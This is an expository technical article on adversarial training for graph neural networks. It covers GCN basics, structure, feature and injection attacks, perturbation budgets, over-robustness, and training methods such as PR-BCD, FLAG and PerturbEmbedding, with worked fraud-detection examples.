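# Adversarial training for graph neural networks and its limits against unseen attacks

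## Graph neural networks, attacks on them, and what counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a search algorithm looks for the small change to the input that hurts the model most, and the model then learns from the changed input. The method first proved effective on images, where the change is a faint pattern spread over the pixels. Graph neural networks (GNNs) take as input a set of objects and the links between them, which gives an attacker more to tamper with, including the links, the descriptions of the objects, and the number of objects. A GNN that has learned to withstand one kind of tampering may still fail against another.

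### Graphs and the graph convolutional network

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In payment fraud detection, for example, each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that have exchanged money. Investigators have labeled a few accounts as fraudulent or honest, and the task, called node classification, is to label the rest. These graphs can be very large. *GraphFAS* (2026), which describes a system in use at the Chinese payment service Alipay, reports hundreds of millions of users and fraud detection that prevents losses of millions of yuan a day.

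Two tables of numbers describe a graph with $n$ nodes. The $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and $0$ otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, which lists the platform's data on that node, such as an account's age and usual payment size. $m$ of the nodes have a label $y_i$.

A GNN predicts labels by message passing: each layer updates a node's representation, a row of numbers, from the representations of its neighbours. The best-known design is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One GCN layer computes

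$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations of all nodes at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, so that the sum includes a node's own representation as well as its neighbours'. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of each node's link count in $\tilde A$. Multiplying $\tilde A$ by $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ on both sides divides the message from node $j$ to node $i$ by $\sqrt{\tilde D_{ii}\tilde D_{jj}}$, which keeps nodes with many links from dominating the sum. Training adjusts the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

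Kipf and Welling stack two of these layers and convert the output into a probability for each class, so a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node. One of their test graphs, Cora, is also common in research on attacks. Its nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, connected by 5,429 citation links, and its classes are seven topics. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per topic.

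Pooling information from neighbours works because linked nodes tend to share a label, a tendency known as homophily. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that pooling also lets an attacker change the prediction for a node by altering nearby nodes, without touching the node's own edges or features. According to Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, fraudulent nodes tend to hide by connecting to honest ones or imitating their features. This creates heterophily, links between nodes with different labels, which causes ordinary GNNs to miss the fraud.

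### An account simple enough to work by hand

Suppose each account has a single feature, $+1$ for suspicious behaviour and $-1$ for ordinary. One account has three neighbours, and all four accounts have feature $+1$. The classifier is a simplified GCN with one layer, a weight of one and no nonlinearity. It takes a plain average over the account and its neighbours instead of using the square-root scaling. It labels the account fraudulent if the average is zero or positive and honest if the average is negative. The average here is $4/4=1$, so the account is labelled fraudulent.

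Now the fraudster arranges payments with ordinary accounts, each with feature $-1$. After $k$ new links the average is

$$\frac{4-k}{4+k},$$

which runs through 0.6, 0.33, 0.14 and 0 for the first four. The fifth link brings it to $(4-5)/9=-1/9$, and the label flips to honest.

Deleting edges helps the fraudster less. If the fraudster deletes all three original links, the account still has its own $+1$, so the average stays at 1. But each deletion lowers the sum by one, as does each link to an ordinary account, so a mixture of deletions and insertions also needs five changes in total.

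### What an attacker can change, and when

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, separated structure attacks, which change $A$ by adding or removing edges, from feature attacks, which change $X$. A budget limits the number of changes in both. In an injection attack, the attacker leaves the existing edges and features unchanged and adds new nodes, choosing their features and edges. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, write the result as a larger adjacency matrix with the original $A$ in one corner. They prove that for any model that uses the edges and whose predictions don't depend on how the nodes are numbered, there is some graph on which injected nodes change a prediction. The proof does not give the number of nodes needed for a particular graph.

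The number of changes needed to flip the label of the account above depends on the kind of change. Changing a neighbour's feature from $+1$ to $-1$ lowers the sum by two and leaves the number of members at four, so three such changes bring the average to $(4-6)/4=-1/2$ and flip the label. Injected accounts with feature $-1$ have exactly the same effect as new links to ordinary accounts, and it takes five of them to flip the label. If the attacker can give an injected account any feature value, one is enough, because a single account with feature $-5$ brings the average to $(4-5)/5=-1/5$.

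Which of these is realistic depends on the setting. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of fraudsters who fake connections to several customers with high credit scores to evade a detector. Fraudsters would need access to the database to rewrite edges between other people's accounts, but not to open new accounts, which is why Choi and colleagues study injection by fraud gangs. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that real adversaries may not be able to rewrite arbitrary edges, as many published attacks assume they can.

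Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the graph after the model is trained, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training, and the model trains on the altered version. How clearly the two can be separated depends on whether the test nodes are in the training graph. In transductive learning, the test nodes are present during training without their labels, which is how Cora is normally used. In inductive learning, they are absent, as with accounts opened after the detector is deployed. Zügner and colleagues observe that in the transductive case, tampering with test nodes before training also tampers with the training data, so they also test their attack on retrained models.

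Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the graph and the labels. A grey-box attacker has the training data but not the parameters, and typically trains a surrogate model to plan the attack on. Jin and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who has neither parameters nor training labels but may query the model for its outputs. Zou and colleagues use "black-box" more loosely, for an attacker who has the labels of the training and validation nodes, which Jin and colleagues would class as grey-box. Defenders mostly care about the white-box case because it is closest to the worst case.

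Six attacks come up again and again:

- Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, changes edges and features one at a time to make a model mislabel one chosen node.
- Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann, is a poisoning attack that changes edges of the training graph so that a model trained on it does badly overall.
- PGD (projected gradient descent), which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted to edges, gives every possible edge change a probability, follows the gradient of the loss, and pulls the probabilities back within the budget after each step.
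- PR-BCD, by Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, does the same on random blocks of possible edges, which saves enough memory to attack graphs with millions of nodes.
- TDGIA, by Zou and colleagues, injects nodes next to structurally weak spots in the graph at test time and then tunes their features.
- G-NIA, by Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, is a trained generator that produces one malicious node for a given target, again at test time.

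Attacks can flip many predictions with a small budget. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-ran seven attacks under a common protocol against properly tuned models. On Cora, with a budget of one change at test time, Nettack flipped 29.6% of the targets that a GCN had classified correctly, PGD 29.3% and PR-BCD 32.1%. When the GCN was retrained on the altered graph, the figures rose to between 31.7% and 33.5%. These are not error rates for Cora as a whole, because the 50 targets in each run were chosen to include nodes with many and few links and with high and low confidence.

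Injection attacks appear even more effective. Tao and colleagues report that G-NIA, by adding one node and one edge each time, caused misclassification in 99.9% of cases on a Reddit graph and 98.8% on a network of co-purchased products. TDGIA lowered accuracy on a large citation network by 8.08%, versus 3.7% for the best entry in a 2020 competition on the same task. The two results are hard to compare because G-NIA adds a new node for each target, while TDGIA added one for every hundred targets.

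### The objective of adversarial training

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

$G=(A,X)$ is the clean training graph and $\tilde G$ is an altered version of it. The perturbation set $\mathcal B(G)$ contains all the altered graphs that the attacker is assumed able to produce. In the work of Gosch and colleagues, these are the graphs that differ from $G$ by at most $\Delta$ edge changes in total (the global budget), optionally with at most $\Delta_i$ changes around each node $i$ (the local budget). Choosing good values for these budgets is a separate problem. $f_\theta$ is the GNN with parameters $\theta$, and $f_\theta(\tilde G)_i$ is its prediction for node $i$ on the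 altered graph. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong that prediction is, given the true label $y_i$. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The sum covers the $m$ labelled nodes.

The inner maximum is the attacker's part and is called inner maximisation. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the worst altered graph instead of the clean one. Xu and colleagues adopted the scheme from image classifiers and were the first to train GNNs this way with a gradient-based attack on the edges.

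A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every graph in a stated perturbation set. Proofs for real networks are more complex, but the one for the account with three neighbours is short. The account's sum starts at four and each edge change lowers it by at most one, so the average cannot fall below zero under a local budget of four.

### Four ways for an attack to be new

The idea of an unseen attack comes from image classification. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested whether classifiers trained to withstand small changes to every pixel could also withstand attacks that imitate fog, snow or compression artefacts. Their robustness carried over only to a limited extent, and training on more attacks did not easily improve the results.

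Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, gave the idea a formal shape. Let $S$ be the set of changes that the learner trains against and $T$ the set that the attacker actually uses. The attacker is foreseen if $T$ lies inside $S$, and unforeseen if $T$ strictly contains $S$. Write $L_S(f)$ for the expected worst-case loss of model $f$ under $S$, and $\hat L_S(f)$ for the same quantity on the training examples. The shortfall then splits in two:

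$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much worse the model does when the attacker is stronger than expected, and it cannot be positive when the attacker was foreseen. The second measures how much worse the model does on fresh data than on the training examples, and it remains whether or not the attacker was foreseen.

Attacks on graphs need a finer classification because they can be new in four ways. The table shows what each of these means for the account with three neighbours if the model was trained against at most four edge changes around any node.

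| What is new | Example | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|
| The search algorithm, within the same perturbation set | PR-BCD after training with PGD, under the same budget | None: four edge changes cannot flip the label, whoever picks them |
| The size of the budget | PGD with more edge changes than in training | A fifth link to an ordinary account flips the label |
| The kind of change | TDGIA or G-NIA after training on edge changes | Three altered features, or one injected account with an extreme feature, flip the label |
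| The stage | Metattack | Training on a tampered graph could turn the classifier's weight negative and flip the label with all the account's links intact |

An exact solution to the min-max problem would protect against new search algorithms, because no algorithm could find a graph in $\mathcal B(G)$ with a higher loss than the maximum. With cross-entropy, a model that mislabels a node gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that node is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Since no node's loss is negative, a worst-case sum below $\ln 2$ means that the model classifies every labelled node correctly on every graph in the set. If the sum is higher, the model may misclassify some nodes.

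Even this protection holds only for the training graph. The sum runs over that graph's $m$ labelled nodes, and an account that opens next month appears in neither $A$ nor the sum. The protection therefore does not cover the second of the two brackets, from training examples to fresh data.

The other three kinds of novelty fall outside the training problem. A graph with more edge changes than the budget allows is not in $\mathcal B(G)$, so the objective gives no reason to expect either a gradual decline or a collapse in accuracy. If $\mathcal B(G)$ contains only edge changes, the node features $X$ never vary during training. A graph with an injected node is not in $\mathcal B(G)$ either, because its adjacency matrix has an extra row and column. The formal definition of Dai and colleagues does not quite cover these cases, because a set of feature changes does not contain a set of edge changes.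 It applies once the attacker may make both kinds of change.

A poisoning attacker alters the graph before the learner trains on it, whereas the min-max problem assumes that the learner starts from a clean graph and the attacker acts afterwards. Under poisoning, the learner therefore builds the perturbation set around the altered graph, and this set may or may not contain the clean graph.

The same attack can be new in different ways depending on how it is used. Nettack can change features as well as edges, and researchers run it with and without retraining the model. The 2023 paper *Poisoning × Evasion* adapts the search method behind PR-BCD, originally an evasion attack, for poisoning. An attack can also differ from earlier ones in several ways at once, in which case a drop in accuracy does not show which difference caused it.

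In practice, even protection against new search algorithms is incomplete, because nobody solves the inner maximisation exactly on a graph of useful size. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are about 6.7 trillion ways to change just two edges. Training instead relies on a search such as PGD, which returns the worst graph it finds, and another algorithm may find a worse one within the same budget.

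## Setting the limits of the attacker for training

The min-max problem is defined over a fixed perturbation set, so the first decision in adversarial training is which altered graphs to include in it. Changing the set later requires training again.

The limits are fairly easy to set for an image classifier. The trainer lets the attacker shift every pixel by a few brightness levels out of 255. People see the same picture before and after, so the correct label stays the same, and any change in the classifier's answer is an error.

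The smallest change an attacker can make to a graph's links is to add or remove a whole edge, and for an account with one neighbour that edge may be the entire neighbourhood. Nobody can check the result by eye. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* that whether two graphs "look similar" is vague and subjective.

Some researchers limit the attacker with statistics instead of visual inspection. Nettack keeps the distribution of degrees (the number of links each node has) close to the original, but this does not ensure that the nodes' true labels stay the same. Suppose an attacker replaces a link between two fraudulent accounts, $i$ and $j$, and a link between two honest ones, $u$ and $v$, with the links $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$. Each account keeps the same number of links, but the new links join fraudulent accounts to honest ones. Gosch,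 Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that repeating this swap can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one without changing the degree distribution.

Statistical tests are also easy to get around. Jo and colleagues tried four of them on Cora, with PGD changing between 4% and 20% of the edges. They then let PGD propose four times as many edges as the budget allowed and kept the ones that disturbed the statistic least. The test scores fell by 64% to 100%, while the attack's effect fell by at most 2 percentage points. None of the tests found a significant difference until the attacker changed more than 10% of the edges. Their replacement, a trained model that scores how much each edge looks like an attack, beat eleven alternatives in 23 of 28 comparisons. But even a better detector doesn't determine whether the label should have changed.

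### Global and local budgets

Most researchers simply limit the number of edge changes. With a global budget $\Delta$, the perturbation set is

$$\mathcal B_{\Delta}(G)=\Big\{\tilde A:\ \sum_{i<j}\big|\tilde A_{ij}-A_{ij}\big|\le\Delta\Big\},$$

where $\tilde A$ is the altered adjacency matrix and the condition $i<j$ means that each link counts once. Local budgets $\Delta_i$ add a limit for every node:

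$$\mathcal B_{\Delta,\Delta_i}(G)=\Big\{\tilde A\in\mathcal B_{\Delta}(G):\ \sum_{j}\big|\tilde A_{ij}-A_{ij}\big|\le\Delta_i\ \text{ for every node } i\Big\}.$$

A global budget that is a small percentage of a graph's edges can far exceed the number of links a typical node has. Gosch and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a citation network of machine-learning papers, where they put a 5% budget at 798 edge changes. The average degree is 5.68, and most nodes have a degree below three. The figure of 798 counts every link twice, once from each end. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a search-based attack, lists 2,810 nodes and 7,981 links for the graph, and 5% of those links is 399.

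Even 399 changes can do a lot of damage. Each new link gives two papers a false neighbour, so 399 links add 798 false neighbours. If the attacker only joins papers that have two links each and always pairs different topics, 399 papers, or 14% of the graph, end up with as many false links as real ones. Real attacks concentrate their changes in this way. When Gosch and colleagues ran PR-BCD against a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%, most of the nodes whose predicted class it changed had received more changes than they originally had links.

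To fix this, they limit the number of edge changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down, and enforce this local budget with their own attack, LR-BCD. On arXiv, a much larger citation graph with about 170,000 nodes, they use a quarter of the degree.

| Links the node has | Changes under the half rule | Changes under the quarter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
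| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |

Under the half rule, a node with one neighbour has a budget of zero. A new link uses up budget at both ends, so the attacker cannot add a link to such a node during training, even if the other node has budget left. The node's prediction can still change, because a two-layer GCN also uses the neighbour's neighbours, which the attacker may alter. Most nodes in Cora-ML have one or two links, so their budget is zero or one.

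### When the right label changes too

The case for such tight limits rests on an experiment by Gosch, Sturm and colleagues on artificial graphs. They generated the graphs with a contextual stochastic block model, which gives each node one of two labels with equal probability. It then draws the node's 21 feature values from a bell curve whose centre depends on the label, and links two nodes with a probability of 0.63% if their labels match and 0.15% if they differ. These probabilities imitate Cora and produce about four links per node in a graph of 1,000 nodes.

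Because the researchers knew how the graphs were generated, they could compute the most likely label of any node on any altered graph. The Bayes classifier, which always picks this label, has the highest accuracy possible. They varied $K$, the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. A larger $K$ makes the features more informative about the label. At $K=1.5$, the Bayes classifier is right 76.5% of the time from the features alone and 93.1% of the time when it also uses the links. At $K=5$, the figures are 99.3% and 99.8%, so the links barely improve accuracy.

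For each value of $K$, they generated ten graphs and added a new node to each graph 1,000 times. They then connected the new node to nodes of the other class, which they prove is among the quickest ways to change its most likely label. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely label changed.

| Edge changes | $K=0.5$ | $K=1.5$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
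| 2 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| As many as the node's degree | 60.0 | 49.1 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 92.9 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

Where the links matter, a budget equal to a node's degree changes the most likely label for a large share of nodes, and a budget two changes larger does so for most of them. The percentages would differ on real graphs, which have more classes and links that are not independent of each other. But the basic reason is probably the same there, since most nodes have few links and a few false ones outweigh them.

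Ordinary robustness tests can count a model's failure as a success. Suppose that most accounts with at least as many ordinary neighbours as suspicious ones are honest. The account with three suspicious neighbours is then most likely honest once it has three ordinary links, but the simplified GCN keeps the label "fraudulent" until the fifth. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call this over-robustness. They define a model $f$ as over-robust at a node if it agrees with a reference classifier $g$ on the clean graph and keeps its prediction on some altered graph where $g$ changes its own.

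To measure it, they count how many edge changes around a node $f$ withstands, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. Call this $R(f)$, and let $R(f,g)$ be the same average when only label-preserving changes count. The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

With $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to the degree, 30.3% of a GCN's robustness was over-robustness under a weak attack that links the target to the most similar-looking nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, which flips the GCN's answer sooner, the share was 11.4%. The usual robustness scores ranked the models in the same order as the corrected scores under strong attacks, but the order could change considerably under weak ones.

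The Bayes classifier is unknown for real graphs, so the evidence of over-robustness there is indirect. A GCN on Cora-ML kept its prediction for the median node with one link through more than ten changes to the graph. The researchers suspect over-robustness in such cases but cannot prove it.

The "right" label in these experiments is only the most probable one given the features and links, so it can differ from an attacker's true label. A fraudster who befriends ten honest customers is still a fraudster. But a detector that keeps calling such accounts fraudulent will do the same to honest customers with similar features and links, who outnumber the fraudsters under the recipe. Over-robustness can also help a criminal who takes over an honest account, because the detector goes on calling the account honest as its links change. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues lowered the over-robust share from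 30.3% to 20.9%, without hurting test accuracy, by combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links.

### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

The min-max problem uses the original label $y_i$ for every graph in the set. If the set includes graphs on which another label has become more likely, the trainer is in effect teaching the model wrong answers. In the test above on artificial graphs with $K=1.5$, a model that starts out correct and never changes its answer within three edge changes ends up giving the less likely label on 38.2% of the nodes. This conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the choice of set. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues prove that the best classifier for a newly added node loses no accuracy by being robust when robustness counts only label-preserving changes and over-robustness is penalized.

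When the set of changes allowed to the attacker is too wide, the easiest way for a model to become robust is to stop using the links. Gosch and colleagues illustrate this on the Karate Club graph, a small network of friendships in a sports club that researchers often use as a toy example. Their model computes scores for each member from that member's features, then mixes the scores with a learned matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{uv}$ is the weight of member $v$'s scores in the prediction for member $u$. After adversarial training with only a global budget, the matrix hardly depended on the friendships, which made the model very robust to changed links. When training also included local budgets, the learned matrix still used the friendships.

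The Karate Club pictures illustrate the pattern without accuracy figures, but the learned weights showed the same pattern on four citation graphs. It is hard to detect from accuracy on the clean graph. On Cora-ML, accuracy was 82.5% after training with the global budget alone and 83.3% with local budgets, and on Pubmed, a network of medical papers, it was 80.4% and 80.5%. The gap was larger on Cora, at 79.9% versus 82.4%, though each figure averages only three random splits of the data. Papers' features are closely related to their topic, so a model can neglect the citations without losing much accuracy. In the artificial graphs with $K=0.5$, the same neglect would lower accuracy much more, since even the Bayes classifier falls from 90.3% to 59.0% without the links.

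If the set of allowed changes is too narrow, it leaves out real attacks. Under the half rule, the model never trains on a one-link node that gains a second link. This may be right for a paper with one citation, because a single false link can change its most likely topic. The rule is a poor fit for fraud, where a newly opened account has few links and its owner has a strong incentive to add more. At $K=3$, the rule also leaves out many altered graphs on which the model should keep its prediction, since 78% of the nodes kept their most likely label after as many changes as they had links. At $K=1.5$, only about half of the nodes kept it, and no budget based on degree alone can separate them from the rest.

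Gosch and colleagues concede that there is no clear strategy for finding the best local budget and that experts in each application have to set it. The choice also affects which attacks the model resists. Models trained with and without local budgets each did better against the attack used in their training.

### Writing down the set for a real attacker

In a real application, it makes more sense to set the limits by what the attacker controls than by a percentage of edges. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) divides a graph's possible edges into fixed ones, which nobody can alter, and fragile ones, which the attacker can add or remove. If every existing edge is fixed and every missing one is fragile, the attacker can only add edges. Global and local budgets then limit changes to the fragile edges. *AuditVotes* (2025) uses a simpler variant with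 one budget for added edges and another for deleted ones.

Take a social network with 10,000 accounts, 50 of them fakes run by one person. The owner can link a fake to anybody who accepts and can delete the fakes' own links, but cannot touch a link between two other people. If $C$ is the set of fakes, the perturbation set is

$$\Big\{\tilde A:\ \tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}\ \text{unless } i\in C \text{ or } j\in C;\ \ \sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\big|\tilde A_{ij}-A_{ij}\big|\le\Delta;\ \ \sum_j\big|\tilde A_{ij}-A_{ij}\big|\le\Delta_i\ \text{for all } i\Big\}.$$

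The first condition alone removes 99% of the possible changes, because only 498,725 of the 49,995,000 pairs of accounts include a fake. The costs $c_{ij}$ follow the observation in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) that a link between two fakes costs an attacker less than a link to a normal user whose account the attacker must first compromise. If the first costs 1 and the second 10, a budget of 200 buys 200 links among the fakes or 20 to compromised users. Wang and Gong also limit the number of changes per node, since social networks often limit how many friends a user can have.

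The platform's records of past cases are the natural source for the numbers. Investigators can also check whether the labels hold, by looking at a sample of accounts altered up to the limit and deciding whether they would still give the same verdict. A written description of the set might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What to record | Entry for the fake-account detector |
|---|---|
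| What the attacker controls | Up to 50 fake accounts |
| Fragile edges | Any with a fake account at one end |
| Global budget | Total cost of 200, each link counted once |
| Local budget | Fakes: the platform's friend limit. Others: 3 links, the most seen in past cases |
| Outside the set | Changed features, newly opened accounts |
| Check on labels | Investigators' verdicts on 100 accounts altered up to the limit |

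Other applications lead to different entries. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the attacker controls a few compromised computers. They can use these to open harmless or malicious connections to random machines and can add new machines to the graph, but they cannot edit the graph's features directly. Where an attacker can change features, the description needs a separate limit on those changes. For example, *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) combines fragile edges, global and per-node budgets, and a bound on attribute changes. The entry on how to count links is easy to leave out, but without it a 5% budget on Cora-ML could mean either 399 or 798 changes.

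## Producing the worst-case graph at each training step

At each training step, the trainer searches the fixed perturbation set for a graph on which the current model does badly. The graph that hurt the model most before an update may do little harm after it, so the trainer repeats the search each time the weights change. Practical methods find a graph that is bad for the model but probably not the worst, and they differ in which part of the set they search and how much computation they need.

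### The training loop

Gosch and colleagues send the whole training graph through the model at once, so each pass (an epoch) updates the weights once. Their training loop runs as follows.

1. For the first ten epochs, train on the clean graph.
2. Starting from the clean graph, run 20 steps of an attack, PR-BCD or LR-BCD, against the current model. Keep the altered graph that the attack returns.
3. Compute the loss on this graph and update the weights once, treating the graph as fixed.
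4. Attack the validation nodes, which are labelled nodes kept out of training, in the same way, using the updated model.
5. If the loss on the attacked validation nodes is the lowest so far, save the weights.
6. Go back to step 2. Stop after 200 epochs without a new lowest loss, or after 3,000 epochs in all, and return the saved weights.

They also train on predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes (self-training), which affects how to interpret the results but does not change the training loop.

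Each attack step takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass to get the gradient. Each epoch after the warm-up therefore needs about 41 pairs of passes: 20 for the training attack, one for the update and 20 for the validation attack. Ordinary training needs one pair for the update and one forward pass for validation.

Ten warm-up epochs without attacks make training more stable. A model with random weights classifies no better than chance, so an attack can barely lower its accuracy, and training on the altered graph doesn't help the model learn which links an attacker would target.

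The 20 steps are a compromise between attack strength and computation. When Gosch and colleagues test the finished model, PR-BCD gets 400 steps and 100 more to refine its best result. The test-time attack searches much more thoroughly than the training attack, even when both use the same algorithm and budget. To make up for the short search, Gosch and colleagues multiply LR-BCD's step size by 20 during training.

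The loss in both the attack and the weight update is the tanh-margin loss, which Geisler and colleagues proposed along with PR-BCD. The margin of node $i$ is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class,

$$\psi_i=z_{i,y_i}-\max_{c\neq y_i}z_{i,c},$$

so it is positive when the model is right. The loss is $-\tanh(\psi_i)$, where $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from $-1$ to $1$. Cross-entropy has no such ceiling, which leads an attacker to waste budget. The table shows, for a problem with two classes, how fast each loss rises as the attack lowers the margin.

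| Margin of the node | Cross-entropy | Tanh-margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (safely correct) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 (barely correct) | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| −3 (already wrong) | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Under cross-entropy, the attack gains about twice as much from targeting the node that is already misclassified as from targeting the one it could still flip. Under the tanh-margin loss, nearly all the gain comes from the node near the decision boundary. The weight update under this loss also concentrates on nodes whose classification a small change could correct or break.

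The validation attack determines which epoch's weights are kept. Without it, the trainer would pick the epoch with the best results on clean data, though the model might have been more robust at another epoch. The drawback is that the training attack then both supplies the altered graphs and guides the choice of weights. Selection therefore doesn't test whether any epoch's weights also withstand a different kind of attack.

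### Changing node features

The search is easiest for features, because many of them are ordinary numbers that can shift a little. The attacker adds a matrix $\Delta X$ to the feature matrix and improves it over several steps:

$$\Delta X_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\Delta X_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\Delta X}\,\ell(f_\theta(A,X+\Delta X_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to move each feature value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ limits the total change in each value to $\epsilon$.

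In the example of the account with three neighbours, all four have feature $+1$ and the classifier averages them. Each feature counts for a quarter of the average, so every step lowers all four equally, and at the limit the average is $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the model trains on averages down to 0.5. One new link to an ordinary account lowers the average to 0.6, which is still within that range, but a second lowers it to 0.33, which is not. Training on feature changes can therefore protect against a few edge changes, but only when those edge changes happen to shift the average no more than the feature changes do.

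This procedure takes several search steps for each weight update. FLAG, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2020, also uses those steps to train the weights. It starts from a small random $\Delta X$ and takes a few gradient steps, typically three. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the features can also compute the gradient for the weights with little extra computation. FLAG averages the weight gradients from all the steps and applies the average in a single update, so the model learns from every intermediate perturbation as well as the last one. Kong and colleagues intended FLAG mainly to enlarge the training data and improve accuracy on clean graphs, but other researchers have since used it as a defence, including against injection attacks.

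FLAG's gradient comes from the labelled nodes. In a two-layer GCN, a node more than two links away from any labelled node receives no gradient at all, and on Cora only 140 papers have labels in the usual split. Feng and colleagues (2019) get round this in GraphAT by using the neighbours' predictions in place of a label. For each node $i$ they look for the feature change $r_i$ that makes the node's prediction differ most from those of its neighbours $\mathcal N(i)$:

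$$r_i=\arg\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}D\big(f_\theta(x_i+r),\,f_\theta(x_j)\big).$$

$D$ measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and a single gradient step approximates the worst-case $r_i$. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the same sum at $x_i+r_i$, which pulls the prediction for the altered node back towards those of its neighbours. This makes sense on a homophilic graph, where linked nodes tend to share a class, but it pushes the prediction for a fraudster surrounded by honest customers towards "honest".

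Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, propose to perturb neither the features nor the edges but the nodes' representations, which they call embeddings. Leaving out the nonlinear function, a GNN layer multiplies the adjacency matrix, the features and the weights, and a change to any of them is a change to the product. For edges and features,

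$$(A+\Delta_A)XW=AXW+\Delta_A XW,\qquad A(X+\Delta_X)W=AXW+A\,\Delta_X W.$$

In both cases the right-hand side is the original embedding $H=AXW$ plus some matrix $\Delta_H$. The method, PerturbEmbedding, therefore adds $\Delta_H$ directly, subject to a limit on its size. One version draws $\Delta_H$ at random. The other trains a small generator network to produce the $\Delta_H$ that raises the loss most, and alternates between updating the generator and updating the GNN.

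The algebra is right, but it doesn't make the method robust to every edge attack. The limit on the size of $\Delta_H$ determines which edge changes the method covers, and a few links to very different nodes may exceed that limit. Yang and colleagues also define $\Delta_A$ with entries of 0 and $-1$ only, so their edge perturbations can only delete links. The fraudster in the worked example gained by adding links and got nothing from deleting all three.

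Their main comparison measures accuracy on clean graphs. The table gives a GCN's average accuracy over five runs, in percent. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages in which fewer than a quarter of the links join pages of the same class.

| Training method | Cora | PubMed | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3 | 87.4 | 64.6 | 50.7 |
| GraphAT | 88.4 | 86.8 | 59.2 | 27.9 |
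| PGD on edges | 87.8 | 87.7 | 59.7 | 39.0 |
| FLAG | 87.5 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 50.1 |
| PerturbEmbedding | 88.1 | 88.0 | 68.5 | 56.5 |

On the two citation networks, the differences are about as large as the spread between runs. On Squirrel they are large. GraphAT loses almost half of the GCN's accuracy, as expected of a method that pulls linked nodes together, while PerturbEmbedding gains nearly six points. But PerturbEmbedding's row shows the better of its two versions for each graph, while the other methods had one version each.

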